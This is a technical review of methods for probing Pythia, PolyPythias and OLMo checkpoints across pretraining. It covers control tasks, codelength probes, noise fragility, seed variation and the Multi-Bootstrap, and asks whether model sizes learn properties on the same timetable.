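Selectivity also changes how the layers compare. The figures below are for the linear probe, and two of the control accuracies were calculated from the published selectivity.

| Activations | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on trained word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
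| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on layer 2 is barely more accurate than a probe on an untrained layer. But words are much harder to memorize from layer 2, so Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer 2 probe relies less on word identity and more on something the model has learned.

The same could happen during training. If part-of-speech accuracy stayed flat while control accuracy fell, selectivity would rise, but only because word identity had become harder to decode. Plotting both accuracies at every checkpoint is therefore safer than plotting only selectivity.

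Control tasks have drawn two main criticisms. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues' *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. A control task labels "love" as always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is to memorize the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the same study suggested otherwise. Control accuracy may therefore reflect the model as well as the probe, and selectivity is more useful as a warning sign than as a precise correction.

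A control task should also match the shortcut a probe is likely to use, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves only the effect of position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the shuffled version, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developmental study of sentence-level properties could control for sentence length in the same way.

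### Equal inputs

To give probes on models of different widths the same number of inputs, researchers can use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. For an activation vector x, the reduced vector is

z = W(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation and the k rows of W are the k leading directions. Both should come from the probe's training sentences only. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses k = 64 throughout so that its probes are comparable. At this size, a probe for 17 tags has about 1,100 weights on every Pythia model.

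Reducing a probe's inputs needn't lower its score. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) applied this method to model checkpoints, choosing the best number of directions for each one. Probes on the reduced activations consistently matched or beat probes on the full ones, and the pattern was similar for Pythia 70M and 410M across nine language-understanding datasets. However, choosing the number separately for each checkpoint gives the probes different numbers of inputs again, so comparing model sizes requires a fixed k.

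A fixed k has its own bias. Sixty-four directions are an eighth of the 70M model's activation dimensions and about an eightieth of the 12B model's, and a property could lie in directions that the reduction discards. Repeating the analysis at other values, such as k = 32, 128 and 512, would show whether a difference between sizes depends on k. The full-width result is also worth reporting, since a wider model may really hold more information.

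The number of training sentences matters as much as the number of inputs. With 320 sentences and 2,048 activations per sentence, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Probes for every checkpoint should therefore be trained on the same sentences and compared only by their scores on unseen sentences. Using fewer training sentences can make memorization harder. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400 made part-of-speech probes more selective, but substantially reduced accuracy at predicting which word each word depends on grammatically.

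### Corresponding layers

The easiest way to match layers between models is by relative depth. In a model with L layers, layer l is at depth l/L, so layer 12 of Pythia 410M corresponds to layer 18 of the 12B model. Comparing curves of probe scores over all layers is better than comparing a single pair of layers, because two models may not perform the same computation at the same relative depth.

The probe can also learn which layers to use. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues gave it a weighted average of all layers,

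h′ = α₀h₀ + α₁h₁ + … + α_Lh_L,

where h₀ is the token's vector before any context enters, and trained the layer weights α together with the probe. The average layer number, weighted by α, is the centre of gravity. Dividing it by L makes it comparable across depths. In their BERT runs it dipped into the lower half of the model between steps 100 and 1,000 for every task, then rose until about step 10,000. Much later, topic moved towards lower layers and sentiment towards higher ones, so a probe fixed to one layer could mistake a change of location for a loss of information.

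If one layer's activations are eight times as large as another's, that layer contributes eight times as much to the average at the same weight α, and the centre of gravity no longer shows which layer matters. Dividing each layer's activations by their RMS before averaging solves this. Studies should also state whether they include h₀, which comes directly from the token embedding table.

### Test items with new words

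Testing a probe on new sentences isn't enough if they contain the same giveaway words as the training sentences. Reblitz-Richardson measured this for four sets of paired sentences used to probe OLMo 2 1B, by training a classifier on word counts alone. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the probe trained on the model's activations averages 70% across layers.

| Distinction | Word-count accuracy | Probe onset |
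|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral, one word changed | 86% | Step 1,000 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 80% | Step 2,000 |
| Moral or immoral, dependent on context | 63% | Step 5,000 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 59% | Step 6,000 |

The easier it is to identify the answer from single words, the earlier the onset. The order of onsets therefore doesn't show that models learn morality before grammar, and Reblitz-Richardson warns against using onset order alone as evidence that the model combines words.

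Holding out whole groups of items gives a harder test. The context-dependent set has 200 pairs in four types of construction. One pair contrasts lying to parents to "protect" a brother with lying to "humiliate" him. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with the other three. On the finished model, the probe's accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for word counts. Over the model's training, the probe's accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to 78% at step 5,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000.

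This result rules out memorization of particular words, but it's weaker evidence that the model infers morality from context. A word-count classifier treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, but ordinary word vectors represent them as similar, so a probe could transfer by learning that one side of each pair has more unpleasant words. Running the same test on the token vectors before the first layer would show how much of the 84.8% this explains.

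### Codelength

Accuracy does not measure how difficult it is for a probe to extract the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending n labels from K equally likely classes takes n log₂K bits. If the activations predict the labels, Alice can instead send a probe and only the additional information Bob needs to determine the labels from its predictions.

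Codelength is the total number of bits. In the variational version, it is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here xᵢ is an activation vector, yᵢ is its label, and θ stands for the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a new distribution β. The KL term measures how far β is from α and gives the code length for the probe. The other term is the code length for the labels when they are sent with the probe's help, averaged over weights drawn from β. Software usually uses natural logarithms, so both terms may need to be divided by ln 2 to convert them to bits.

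The online version needs only an ordinary probe. Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels without help, both sides train the same probe on it, and Alice uses that probe to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until block S:

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1 | its activations), for i = 1 to S − 1,

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the total each time. A probe that learns from few examples gets a short code, so this version measures effort by the data needed instead of the size of the probe.

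Both versions distinguish real tags from random ones in cases where accuracy doesn't. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was 96.3% accurate on the control task, which uses random tags, and 93.7% accurate on the real tags. But the random tags took 267,000 bits to encode, compared with 163,000 for the real ones. Codelength ranked the two tasks correctly for all ten probe designs, while accuracy ranked them wrongly for eight.

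Codelength also separates trained from untrained layers, although not always. For part of speech in ELMo's first layer, the codelength was 209,000 bits for the trained model and 273,000 for the one with random layers, while their accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%. For coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) in the second layer, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained model, at 56,800 bits compared with 54,300. The online code was shorter for the trained model, at about 55,000 bits compared with 65,000. It's worth computing both codes when a conclusion depends on a small gap.

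### The Bayesian probe and its two measures

van der Wal and colleagues took their PolyPythias method from Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, who combined the variational code with a linear probe and learned layer weights. Each probe weight w has a bell-shaped distribution instead of a single value, and all the weights attached to one activation share a scale z. The prior is

γ(w, z) ∝ (1/|z|) N(w | 0, z²),

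where N is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance z². This prior strongly favours weights near zero, so every activation the probe uses adds to the codelength. When z shrinks towards zero, the probe effectively drops that activation. Extra activations in a wide model should therefore cost little unless they help, which reduces the problem of unequal widths but may not remove it.

Anyone reimplementing the method should start from Voita and Titov's formula, because the loss printed in the PolyPythias paper presumably contains a misprint. It has a minus sign in front of the prediction error, so minimizing it would reward bad predictions.

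The codelength ratio compares each checkpoint with the untrained model:

Rₜ = Lₜ / L₀.

A ratio of 30% means that encoding the labels and probe takes 30% as many bits at step t as at step 0, so lower is better. Because each model size has its own L₀, two sizes with equal ratios can still have different codelengths, and any quirk in a model's starting weights affects its whole curve. Reporting L₀ in bits alongside the ratio lets readers see this.

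The subspace angle shows whether the probe reads the information from the same directions at two checkpoints. If θ_A and θ_B are the two probes' weight matrices, the steps are:

1. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions as each matrix, and call these Q_A and Q_B.
2. Compute M = Q_AᵀQ_B.
3. Find M's singular values, which lie between 0 and 1.
4. Take the inverse cosine of each one.

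An angle of 0° means the two directions coincide, and 90° means neither has any component along the other. Rescaling a probe does not change the angle. If the researcher reduced the activations separately at each checkpoint, they must map the probes back to the original activation space before computing the angle. A probe v on the reduced vector z corresponds to Wᵀv on the full vector, where W is the reduction matrix.

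The angle between two probes depends on the model's width even when the probes are unrelated. For two random sets of c directions in d dimensions, the typical cosine is about √(c/d). With the 51 part-of-speech tags used in PolyPythias, unrelated probes would be about 51° apart in the 14M model, which has 128 activations per token, and about 77° apart in the 410M model, which has 1,024. Comparisons across sizes therefore need a chance level for each size. Retraining the probe on the same checkpoint gives the opposite reference point, the angle when the model hasn't changed.

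To see how the measures relate, suppose a probe has to label 10,000 words as nouns or other words, and half of them are nouns. Sending the labels without a probe takes 10,000 bits.

| Step (invented data) | Accuracy | Bits for labels | Bits for probe | Codelength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 7,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1,900 | 500 | 2,400 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 | 25% |

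Accuracy doesn't change after step 10,000, but codelength falls by 400 bits because the probe is simpler and more confident. Suppose also that the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) at step 10,000 and (0.8, 0.6) at step 100,000. The cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the angle between them is about 16°. The noun information has become easier to extract, and its direction has changed slightly.

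### Does fragility show what accuracy misses?

Reblitz-Richardson proposes another measure for the period after accuracy levels off. Fragility is about how much random noise a probe can withstand. The main experiment used the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 240 pairs of moral and neutral sentences. At each of 16 layers, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe for 50 passes. The next step was to add normally distributed noise of increasing size σ to the test activations, without retraining the probe. The critical noise is the smallest σ in the series 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 that pushes accuracy below 60%. These are the averages across layers:

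| Step | Accuracy | Critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 94.2% | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 18.4 |
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 95.3% | 4.7 |

Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, accuracy barely changes while critical noise falls by about three quarters. Part of the earlier rise in critical noise is automatic, because a layer whose accuracy starts below 60% gets the minimum value of 0.1 regardless of how much noise it tolerates.

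The later fall in critical noise comes mostly from a change in activation scale. If a sentence lies at distance m on the correct side of a linear probe's boundary, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ leaves it on that side with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halving all the activations halves every m, so half as much noise causes the same number of errors. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by dividing each layer's activations by their RMS at every checkpoint and retraining the probes. Critical noise was then nearly flat, measuring 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

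Activation scale also explains most of the difference in robustness between layers. Late layers seemed up to 14.7 times as robust as early ones, but their activations were about eight times as large. After rescaling, the ratio stayed between 1.8 and 3.1, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints robustness no longer increased steadily with depth.

Reblitz-Richardson nevertheless recommends the raw measure for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer, arguing that scale varies only between layers. The study's own results indicate that scale also changes within layers over time. Raw critical noise fell while the rescaled version stayed flat, even though both averages cover the same 16 layers at every checkpoint. The figures imply that activations shrank roughly fourfold. Developmental studies should therefore use the rescaled measure, which here shows little change after accuracy levels off.

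Two further experiments were inconclusive. With the context-dependent sentences, raw critical noise fell from 5.1 at step 5,000 to 2.5 at step 36,000, averaged over four repetitions of the probing, but rescaling removed this decline too. In OLMo 3 7B, critical noise rose from 2.9 to 6.2 over five checkpoints, but this was measured without rescaling and on a series that stopped at 10.

The best evidence for fragility comes from fine-tuning. Reblitz-Richardson trained the step-1,000 checkpoint further on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Final accuracy was 74% or 75% each time, but critical noise was 7.4, 5.6 and 6.9, respectively. In a finer calculation that corrected for scale, the model trained on repeated statements was still more fragile, differing from the fables model by 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.91). This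 is suggestive but needs repeating, because there was only one fine-tuning run per text.

Several validity checks are also missing. Reblitz-Richardson describes three standard ones without running them:

- **Held-out words:** remove every pair containing a word such as "betray" from training, then test on those pairs.
- **Paraphrases:** test whether the probe still works when the wording changes but the moral content doesn't.
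- **Misleading cues:** build pairs in which features such as sentence length no longer go with the label.

The main accuracy and fragility curves may mostly track how well the model separates morally loaded words from others, because they come from the moral and neutral pairs, where word counts alone reach 86%. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the transfer test between constructions makes the held-out-word and misleading-cue checks unnecessary, but that test used a different set of sentences.

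Two more experiments on the model itself are missing. Dividing by the RMS equalizes the overall size of the activations but not their pattern of variation. Adding noise matched to each layer's pattern could show whether the remaining twofold difference between layers is real. Running the context-dependent probe on the 7B model could show whether the probe's 77% ceiling in the 1B model comes from the model's size or from averaging activations over a whole sentence.

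## Using repeated training runs to measure chance variation

Two models trained by the same recipe can give different probe scores. Sellam and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of frozen BERT models to identify which person a pronoun refers to. For each model, they computed a gender-bias score, which is the correlation across 60 occupations between the pronouns the classifier favours and the balance of men and women in US labour statistics. Averaged over 25 classifiers per model, the score was 0.37 for seed 0 and 0.57 for seed 1, although both runs used the same model size, corpus and settings. If seed 0 had been a small model and seed 1 a large one, a researcher could easily have concluded that larger models are more biased.

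Retraining only the classifier would have understated the chance variation in the bias score. The average score varied by ±0.11 across all 25 BERT runs, while classifier training alone would have produced a variation of ±0.05. Chance variation also depends on the measure, as accuracy on the same test was much steadier, at 62.6 ± 1.2%.

### What a shared data order leaves to chance

Pythia gives every size the same batches, which removes one source of luck from a comparison between sizes but not the others. Suppose the probe score y of a model with size m, data order d and starting weights w is

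y = S(m) + D(d) + I(m, d) + W(m, w),

where S is the average score at that size, D is the effect of the data order on every size, I is any further effect of that order on this size in particular, and W is the effect of the starting weights. For two sizes trained in the same order, the gap is

y₁ − y₂ = (S₁ − S₂) + (I₁ − I₂) + (W₁ − W₂).

Only D cancels. The W terms cannot, because the weight matrices of a 160M model and a 410M model have different dimensions, so no seed can give both the same starting weights. With one run per size, a researcher observes only the sum on the right and cannot tell how much of it is S₁ − S₂.

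A steady trend across many model sizes is stronger evidence that size matters than a gap between two. If size had no effect and the runs were independent, scores would rise at every step across seven sizes only about once in 5,000 times, while two neighbouring sizes would come out in the expected order half the time.

The shared data order can also create false agreement between models. Suppose that probes on all eight Pythia sizes improve suddenly at step 3,000. All eight models processed the same batches just before that step, and those batches may have contained an unusual amount of useful text. Averaging over the eight sizes shrinks W and I but not D, because the eight runs sample only one data order.

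PolyPythias can be used to test whether data order determines when a property appears, because each seed appears to give all five sizes the same batches. If it does, a seed in which the property appears late at 70M should also show it late at 160M and 410M. Starting weights are very unlikely to produce such a correlation, because each size has its own. With ten seeds, the correlation between two sizes has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so this test can only detect a strong effect of order.

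For sizes above 410M, the standard and deduplicated versions of Pythia give two different data orders. If a jump happens at the same step in both, a particular batch probably didn't cause it. The 2.8B models are an exception, because both were probably trained on the standard Pile.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

A probe score is uncertain for two reasons: another training run would give a different model, and another set of test sentences would give a different score. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both at once. It estimates the average score over all the seeds a recipe could have used, and works as follows:

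1. Score every run on every test item, and arrange the results in a table with a row for each item and a column for each run.
2. Draw as many runs as the table has columns, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
3. Draw as many test items as the table has rows, also with replacement, and use these items for every run.
4. Compute the statistic for each drawn run on the drawn items, then average over the runs.
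5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. Sort the results and take the middle 95% as the interval.

If there are several probes per run, step 4 averages over them. The items should be independent of each other, so for part of speech it is better to draw whole sentences than single words. Sellam and colleagues likewise drew occupations rather than sentences when they studied the bias score.

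For large samples, the variance of the average is roughly

σ²(items) / number of items + σ²(runs) / number of runs.

A larger test set therefore shrinks only the first term. Estimating the second requires more than one run. Resampling a small number of runs underestimates it, by a fifth with five runs and a tenth with ten, so the resulting intervals are somewhat too narrow.

A comparison between two sets of models can be paired or unpaired. In a paired design, each model in one set has a partner in the other from the same pretraining run, such as an earlier checkpoint. Step 2 then draws pairs, so luck that affects both partners equally cancels out. In an unpaired design, there are no such partners, so step 2 draws from each set separately. Both designs use the same test items for the two sets. If only one model is available for comparison, such as the original BERT, Sellam and colleagues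 treat it as fixed and report where it falls relative to the interval for the others.

Their main application was an attempt to reduce gender bias. They trained each of the 25 BERT models for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped male and female pronouns. Bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards. The ranges overlap, but a paired analysis, which compared each model with its further-trained version, showed an average reduction of 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

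They then trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start. Average bias was lower still, at 0.192 compared with 0.256 for the models with extra training, but the comparison was unpaired and the difference of 0.064 was not significant (p = 0.132). Resampling only the occupations would have given p = 0.053. Resampling only the runs would have given p = 0.005, so a study that ignored the uncertainty from having just 60 occupations would have reported a clear effect.

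Pairing also makes small changes during training detectable. Sellam and colleagues used only five runs to compare checkpoints at one million and two million steps on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, and the paired analysis gave p < 0.001.

### An invented example with onset steps

Suppose a researcher has ten runs each of a 70M and a 410M model and defines onset as the first checkpoint at which a part-of-speech probe reaches 80% accuracy. The table gives the onsets in thousands of steps.

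| Size | Run 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 410M | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

On average, the larger model reaches the threshold 1,500 steps earlier. But in 29 of the 100 possible pairings of one run from each size, the two models tie or the smaller one gets there first. A study with one run per size would have had almost a three in ten chance of finding no difference or the opposite one.

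Starting weights differ between sizes, so the researcher uses the unpaired design. One draw might include the slow run 7 of the 70M model three times and omit run 3. Resampling only the runs gives an interval of about 500 to 2,600 steps for the difference, which excludes zero. Including the uncertainty from the test set would widen the interval. For that, the researcher also has to draw a new sample of sentences each time and use it to recompute the accuracy curves and onsets of the drawn runs.

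The paired design is right for comparing two properties in the same runs. Suppose a probe for grammatical relations reaches its threshold 1,000 or 2,000 steps after the part-of-speech probe in each 70M run. Every possible draw then gives an average delay between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, although the part-of-speech onsets range from 3,000 to 8,000.

Onset is an awkward statistic for this method. Sellam and colleagues proved that the Multi-Bootstrap works for averages of per-item scores, such as accuracy, and conjectured that it extends to measures that behave like averages in large samples. But an onset measured on a grid of checkpoints can jump by 1,000 steps when a single test sentence changes. Interpolating linearly between neighbouring checkpoints to find where accuracy crosses 80% makes onset smoother. Comparing accuracy at a few fixed steps is safer, because the proof applies directly.

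### Agreement between PolyPythias runs

van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models with different seeds choose the same answers on multiple-choice benchmarks. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two runs agree and c is the share expected by chance. They compared each run with seed 0 of the same size. Agreement peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If a test has four equally common answers, these values correspond to agreement on about 78% and 63% of questions.

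The runs agree most when they have learned least, and Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this is because all the models choose the same wrong default answers at that stage. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) provide evidence for a similar explanation in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each model size, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The differences between runs changed little until about step 16, then shrank rapidly until step 256. During that second period, the models were learning how common each token is and mostly ignoring context, so their predictions had little reason to differ.

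Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context and the runs' predictions diverged, even though each run kept improving. After that, the runs gradually became more alike again, with larger models converging faster. Among the smallest models, predictions differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Runs disagreed much more on rare tokens and content words, such as nouns and verbs, than on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the".

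Pythia's part-of-speech probe scores start to rise around step 1,000, while the runs' predictions are still diverging. The runs' probe scores may still be similar, because models can encode the same property and make different predictions. But the divergence is a good reason to measure how much runs vary in when the scores start to rise, rather than assume the variation is small. High agreement between seeds is also poor evidence of learning unless their scores are well above an untrained baseline.

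### Two unstable runs and what their weights showed

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's final accuracy on four benchmarks with the average for its model size, and flagged runs more than two standard deviations away. They flagged only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, both of which had unusually low scores. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training.

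Two of the ten 410M runs were unstable, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%, so we can't use this figure to predict how often other 410M runs would fail. It shows, however, that a single run can be badly unrepresentative. If both outliers scored five points below the others on a probe, they would lower the 410M average by one point, which could hide a real advantage over smaller models. Studies should report results with and without these seeds. Any rule for excluding runs should rely on training loss, because dropping runs for their low probe scores would bias the result.

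The weights of the two outlier runs departed from the usual pattern long before their benchmark scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that sorts checkpoints into a few states and estimates the usual moves between them. The resulting sequence of states is a run's training map. In a model with five states, stable runs passed through the states in order. Both outliers entered one of the middle states too early, never made the normal move out of it and later returned to an earlier state.

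This approach does not yet give early warning of a failing run. A regression on how many checkpoints each 410M run spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final scores, but it fitted only ten runs, and two of them account for most of that variation, so the near-perfect fit is less impressive than it looks. At 160M, where no run failed, the same method explained 3%. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least the first 120,000 of each 410M run's 143,000 steps for a reliable forecast, and stopping a bad run at that point saves at most a sixth of its training steps.

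States fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M models also identified the two bad 410M runs. But the method compares every statistic with other seeds of the same size, so it can't be applied unchanged to a size with only one run.

### Do starting weights or data cause the variation?

Van der Wal and colleagues intended the six extra 160M runs in PolyPythias to answer this question. Three "data-seed" runs change only the data, and three "weight-seed" runs change only the starting weights. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used both groups to study which training examples move a model towards its final weights. They found that literature helped more early in training, while science and technology helped more later. This pattern was broadly consistent across 18 runs.

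Contrary to the release's description, all three weight-seed runs trained from the original model's starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared the runs' first checkpoints with those of the original model. The weights differed at step 0 but were identical to the original's at step 1, so something had reset them in between. The consistency that Nishida and colleagues found across these runs is therefore no evidence about the effect of starting weights.

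After the reset, the only trace of the new seeds was one gradient computed from the discarded weights, which remained in the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. As a result, the first saved update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original model's, when it should have been close to 1. By the end of training, that one gradient and ordinary rounding differences had left the weight-seed runs about as far from the original model's weights as the data-seed runs, which used a completely different data order.

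The data-seed runs share the original starting weights, but their data orders differ from those of the ordinary runs with seeds 1, 2 and 3, contrary to the release's documentation. The data-seed runs can still show how results vary with the data, but a researcher who rebuilds their batches from the published index files for those seeds will get the wrong text.

Tang and colleagues checked the orders with a simple test that works on any suite with very early checkpoints. Each row of the input embedding table belongs to one token, and early in training a row changes only if its token has appeared. The rows that stay the same between two checkpoints therefore identify the rare tokens missing from the batches in between. If two runs have the same missing tokens at several early checkpoints, they almost certainly share a data order. The same test could confirm that the five PolyPythias sizes share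 batches within each seed.

For a valid comparison, Tang and colleagues trained new 160M models with different starting weights and the original data order. They used the models to study subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with a preference, such as for dogs, passes it to a "student" through data that doesn't mention it. Here the teacher generated number sequences as the data. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain in probability among those students.

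| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing starting weights seems to matter more than sharing a data order. Much of the drop from the first row to the second may be due to rounding differences alone, rather than data order. Tang and colleagues retrained the original model with the same seeds and training software version, but on eight processors instead of 32. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders.

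In OLMo models with one billion parameters, transfer was slightly stronger between models that shared a corpus than between models that shared starting weights, so the Pythia result may not generalize. Preference transfer also differs from a probe score, and none of these experiments measured when a probe succeeds.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found data order and starting weights to be equally important sources of chance variation in another setting. The study trained models with three data orders and five sets of starting weights. Neither choice affected accuracy on test data like the training data, but both affected accuracy on unfamiliar data, often by at least ten points and in extreme cases by more than 90. Because more runs tend to give a wider range, the study used only three of the five sets of starting weights when comparing ranges.

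A similar grid of nine runs of the 160M model, combining three data orders with three sets of starting weights, would settle the question for a part-of-speech probe. Stopping each run at step 10,000 would keep the total to about 650 GPU-hours, based on the 1,030 that Biderman and colleagues report for one full run. A few exact repeats would be worth adding, because without them rounding differences could be mistaken for an effect of data order or starting weights.

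The software version also affects the learning-rate schedule. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX 1.0, which was used to train the PolyPythias, reaches the minimum learning rate around step 115,000 and then holds it, while the current version reaches it only at step 143,000. A new run on the current version therefore follows a different schedule from the released runs, and learning rates calculated from a cosine schedule that ends at step 143,000 are too high for the second half of the PolyPythias runs.

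### Above 410 million parameters

No public Pythia size above 410M has repeated runs on the same version of the data. At those sizes, it is unknown how much onsets vary, how often runs become unstable, and whether starting weights or data matter more.

Results from the smaller sizes give conflicting hints about whether chance matters less as models grow. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models become more alike late in training, which suggests that it does. But of the five sizes, the 410M model had the least regular training maps, even without the two outliers. Its first change of state came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 23,000 steps, whereas in all the 160M runs it came at about step 2,000.

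Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of runs that might help, ten Llama-2-7B models that Madaan and colleagues trained on 210 billion tokens with different seeds. The 21 intermediate checkpoints from these runs are not public.

Biderman and colleagues saw value in repeated runs, but called the estimated $10 million for 25 seeds "ruinously expensive" and judged that training one copy of each model was the best use of their resources. This objection is strong for the largest models, since a single 12B run took 72,300 GPU-hours, more than half the total for all eight sizes. It is much weaker for small models. Nine more runs each of the 70M, 160M and 410M models would take about 36,700 GPU-hours altogether, or about half of one 12B run.

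The 1.4B model falls between these extremes. Nine more full runs would take about 64,000 GPU-hours, but stopping them at step 10,000 would reduce that to about 4,500. This would cost about $13,000 at the roughly $3 per GPU-hour that Biderman and colleagues' estimate implies. The shorter runs would show how much early onsets vary in a model more than three times as large as the largest now covered, but would not reveal any instability later in training.

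Until larger models have repeated runs, a researcher can use the standard deviation of the ten 410M runs as a rough guide. The difference between two single runs has to exceed about 3.2 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. For example, if 410M probe scores have a standard deviation of half a point, a gap of less than 1.6 points between the 1.4B and 6.9B models could easily be chance. This assumes that larger models vary no more between runs than the 410M model does, which nobody has tested.

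## Testing when properties appear and whether size matters

Suites with frequent checkpoints let researchers test three claims that comparing unrelated finished models could not settle: that models of different sizes learn on the same timetable, that different model families learn things in the same order, and that information becomes readable from a model's activations before its answers reflect it. So far, the evidence supports a qualified version of each. Models of different sizes differ more in how much they learn than in when they learn it, model families learn things in the same order if "learned" means reaching a fixed accuracy, and some information is readable at checkpoints where the model's answers are still at chance.

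### Do all sizes learn on the same timetable?

The best evidence comes from PolyPythias, which has ten runs at each of five sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues applied the codelength probe to seven tasks: part of speech, grammatical dependencies, coreference, named entities, semantic tags (labels for kinds of word meaning), sentiment and topic. For each task and size, they tracked macro-F1 (which weights rare and common labels equally), the codelength ratio and the subspace angle.

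At every size, macro-F1 and the codelength ratio improved mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. After that, macro-F1 stayed level on most tasks, except in the smaller models. Size affected the level reached more clearly than the timing, with larger models reaching higher macro-F1 on both grammatical and meaning-related tasks.

The codelength ratio results are more mixed. For part of speech, dependencies and coreference, the ratio ended at similar values at all five sizes. For tasks such as named entities and sentiment, the 160M and 410M models ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower (better) than the three smaller ones. Van der Wal and colleagues describe this as a division at 100 million parameters, but the three smaller models are also shallower, with only six layers. Sentiment may need more layers than part of speech does.

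To compare when properties develop in models of different sizes, they joined each model's scores for all tasks and checkpoints into one series and correlated the series for every pair of sizes. The mean correlation was 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle. They conclude that small models are a strong guide to how the representations of larger ones develop.

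These correlations are less decisive than they look, because any two curves that start low and end high will correlate strongly. Suppose one model's score is flat until step 1,000, rises steadily on a logarithmic scale until step 10,000 and then levels off. A second model follows the same curve with a twofold lag, rising between steps 2,000 and 20,000. Across Pythia's 154 checkpoints, their scores correlate at about 0.97. Combining several tasks raises the correlation further if some tasks have higher scores than others at every size. A tenfold lag would give only about 0.64 on a single task, so the published correlations are good evidence against very large differences in timing, but a twofold difference could easily go unnoticed. Estimating an onset for each of the 50 runs and comparing the averages would test for timing differences more precisely.

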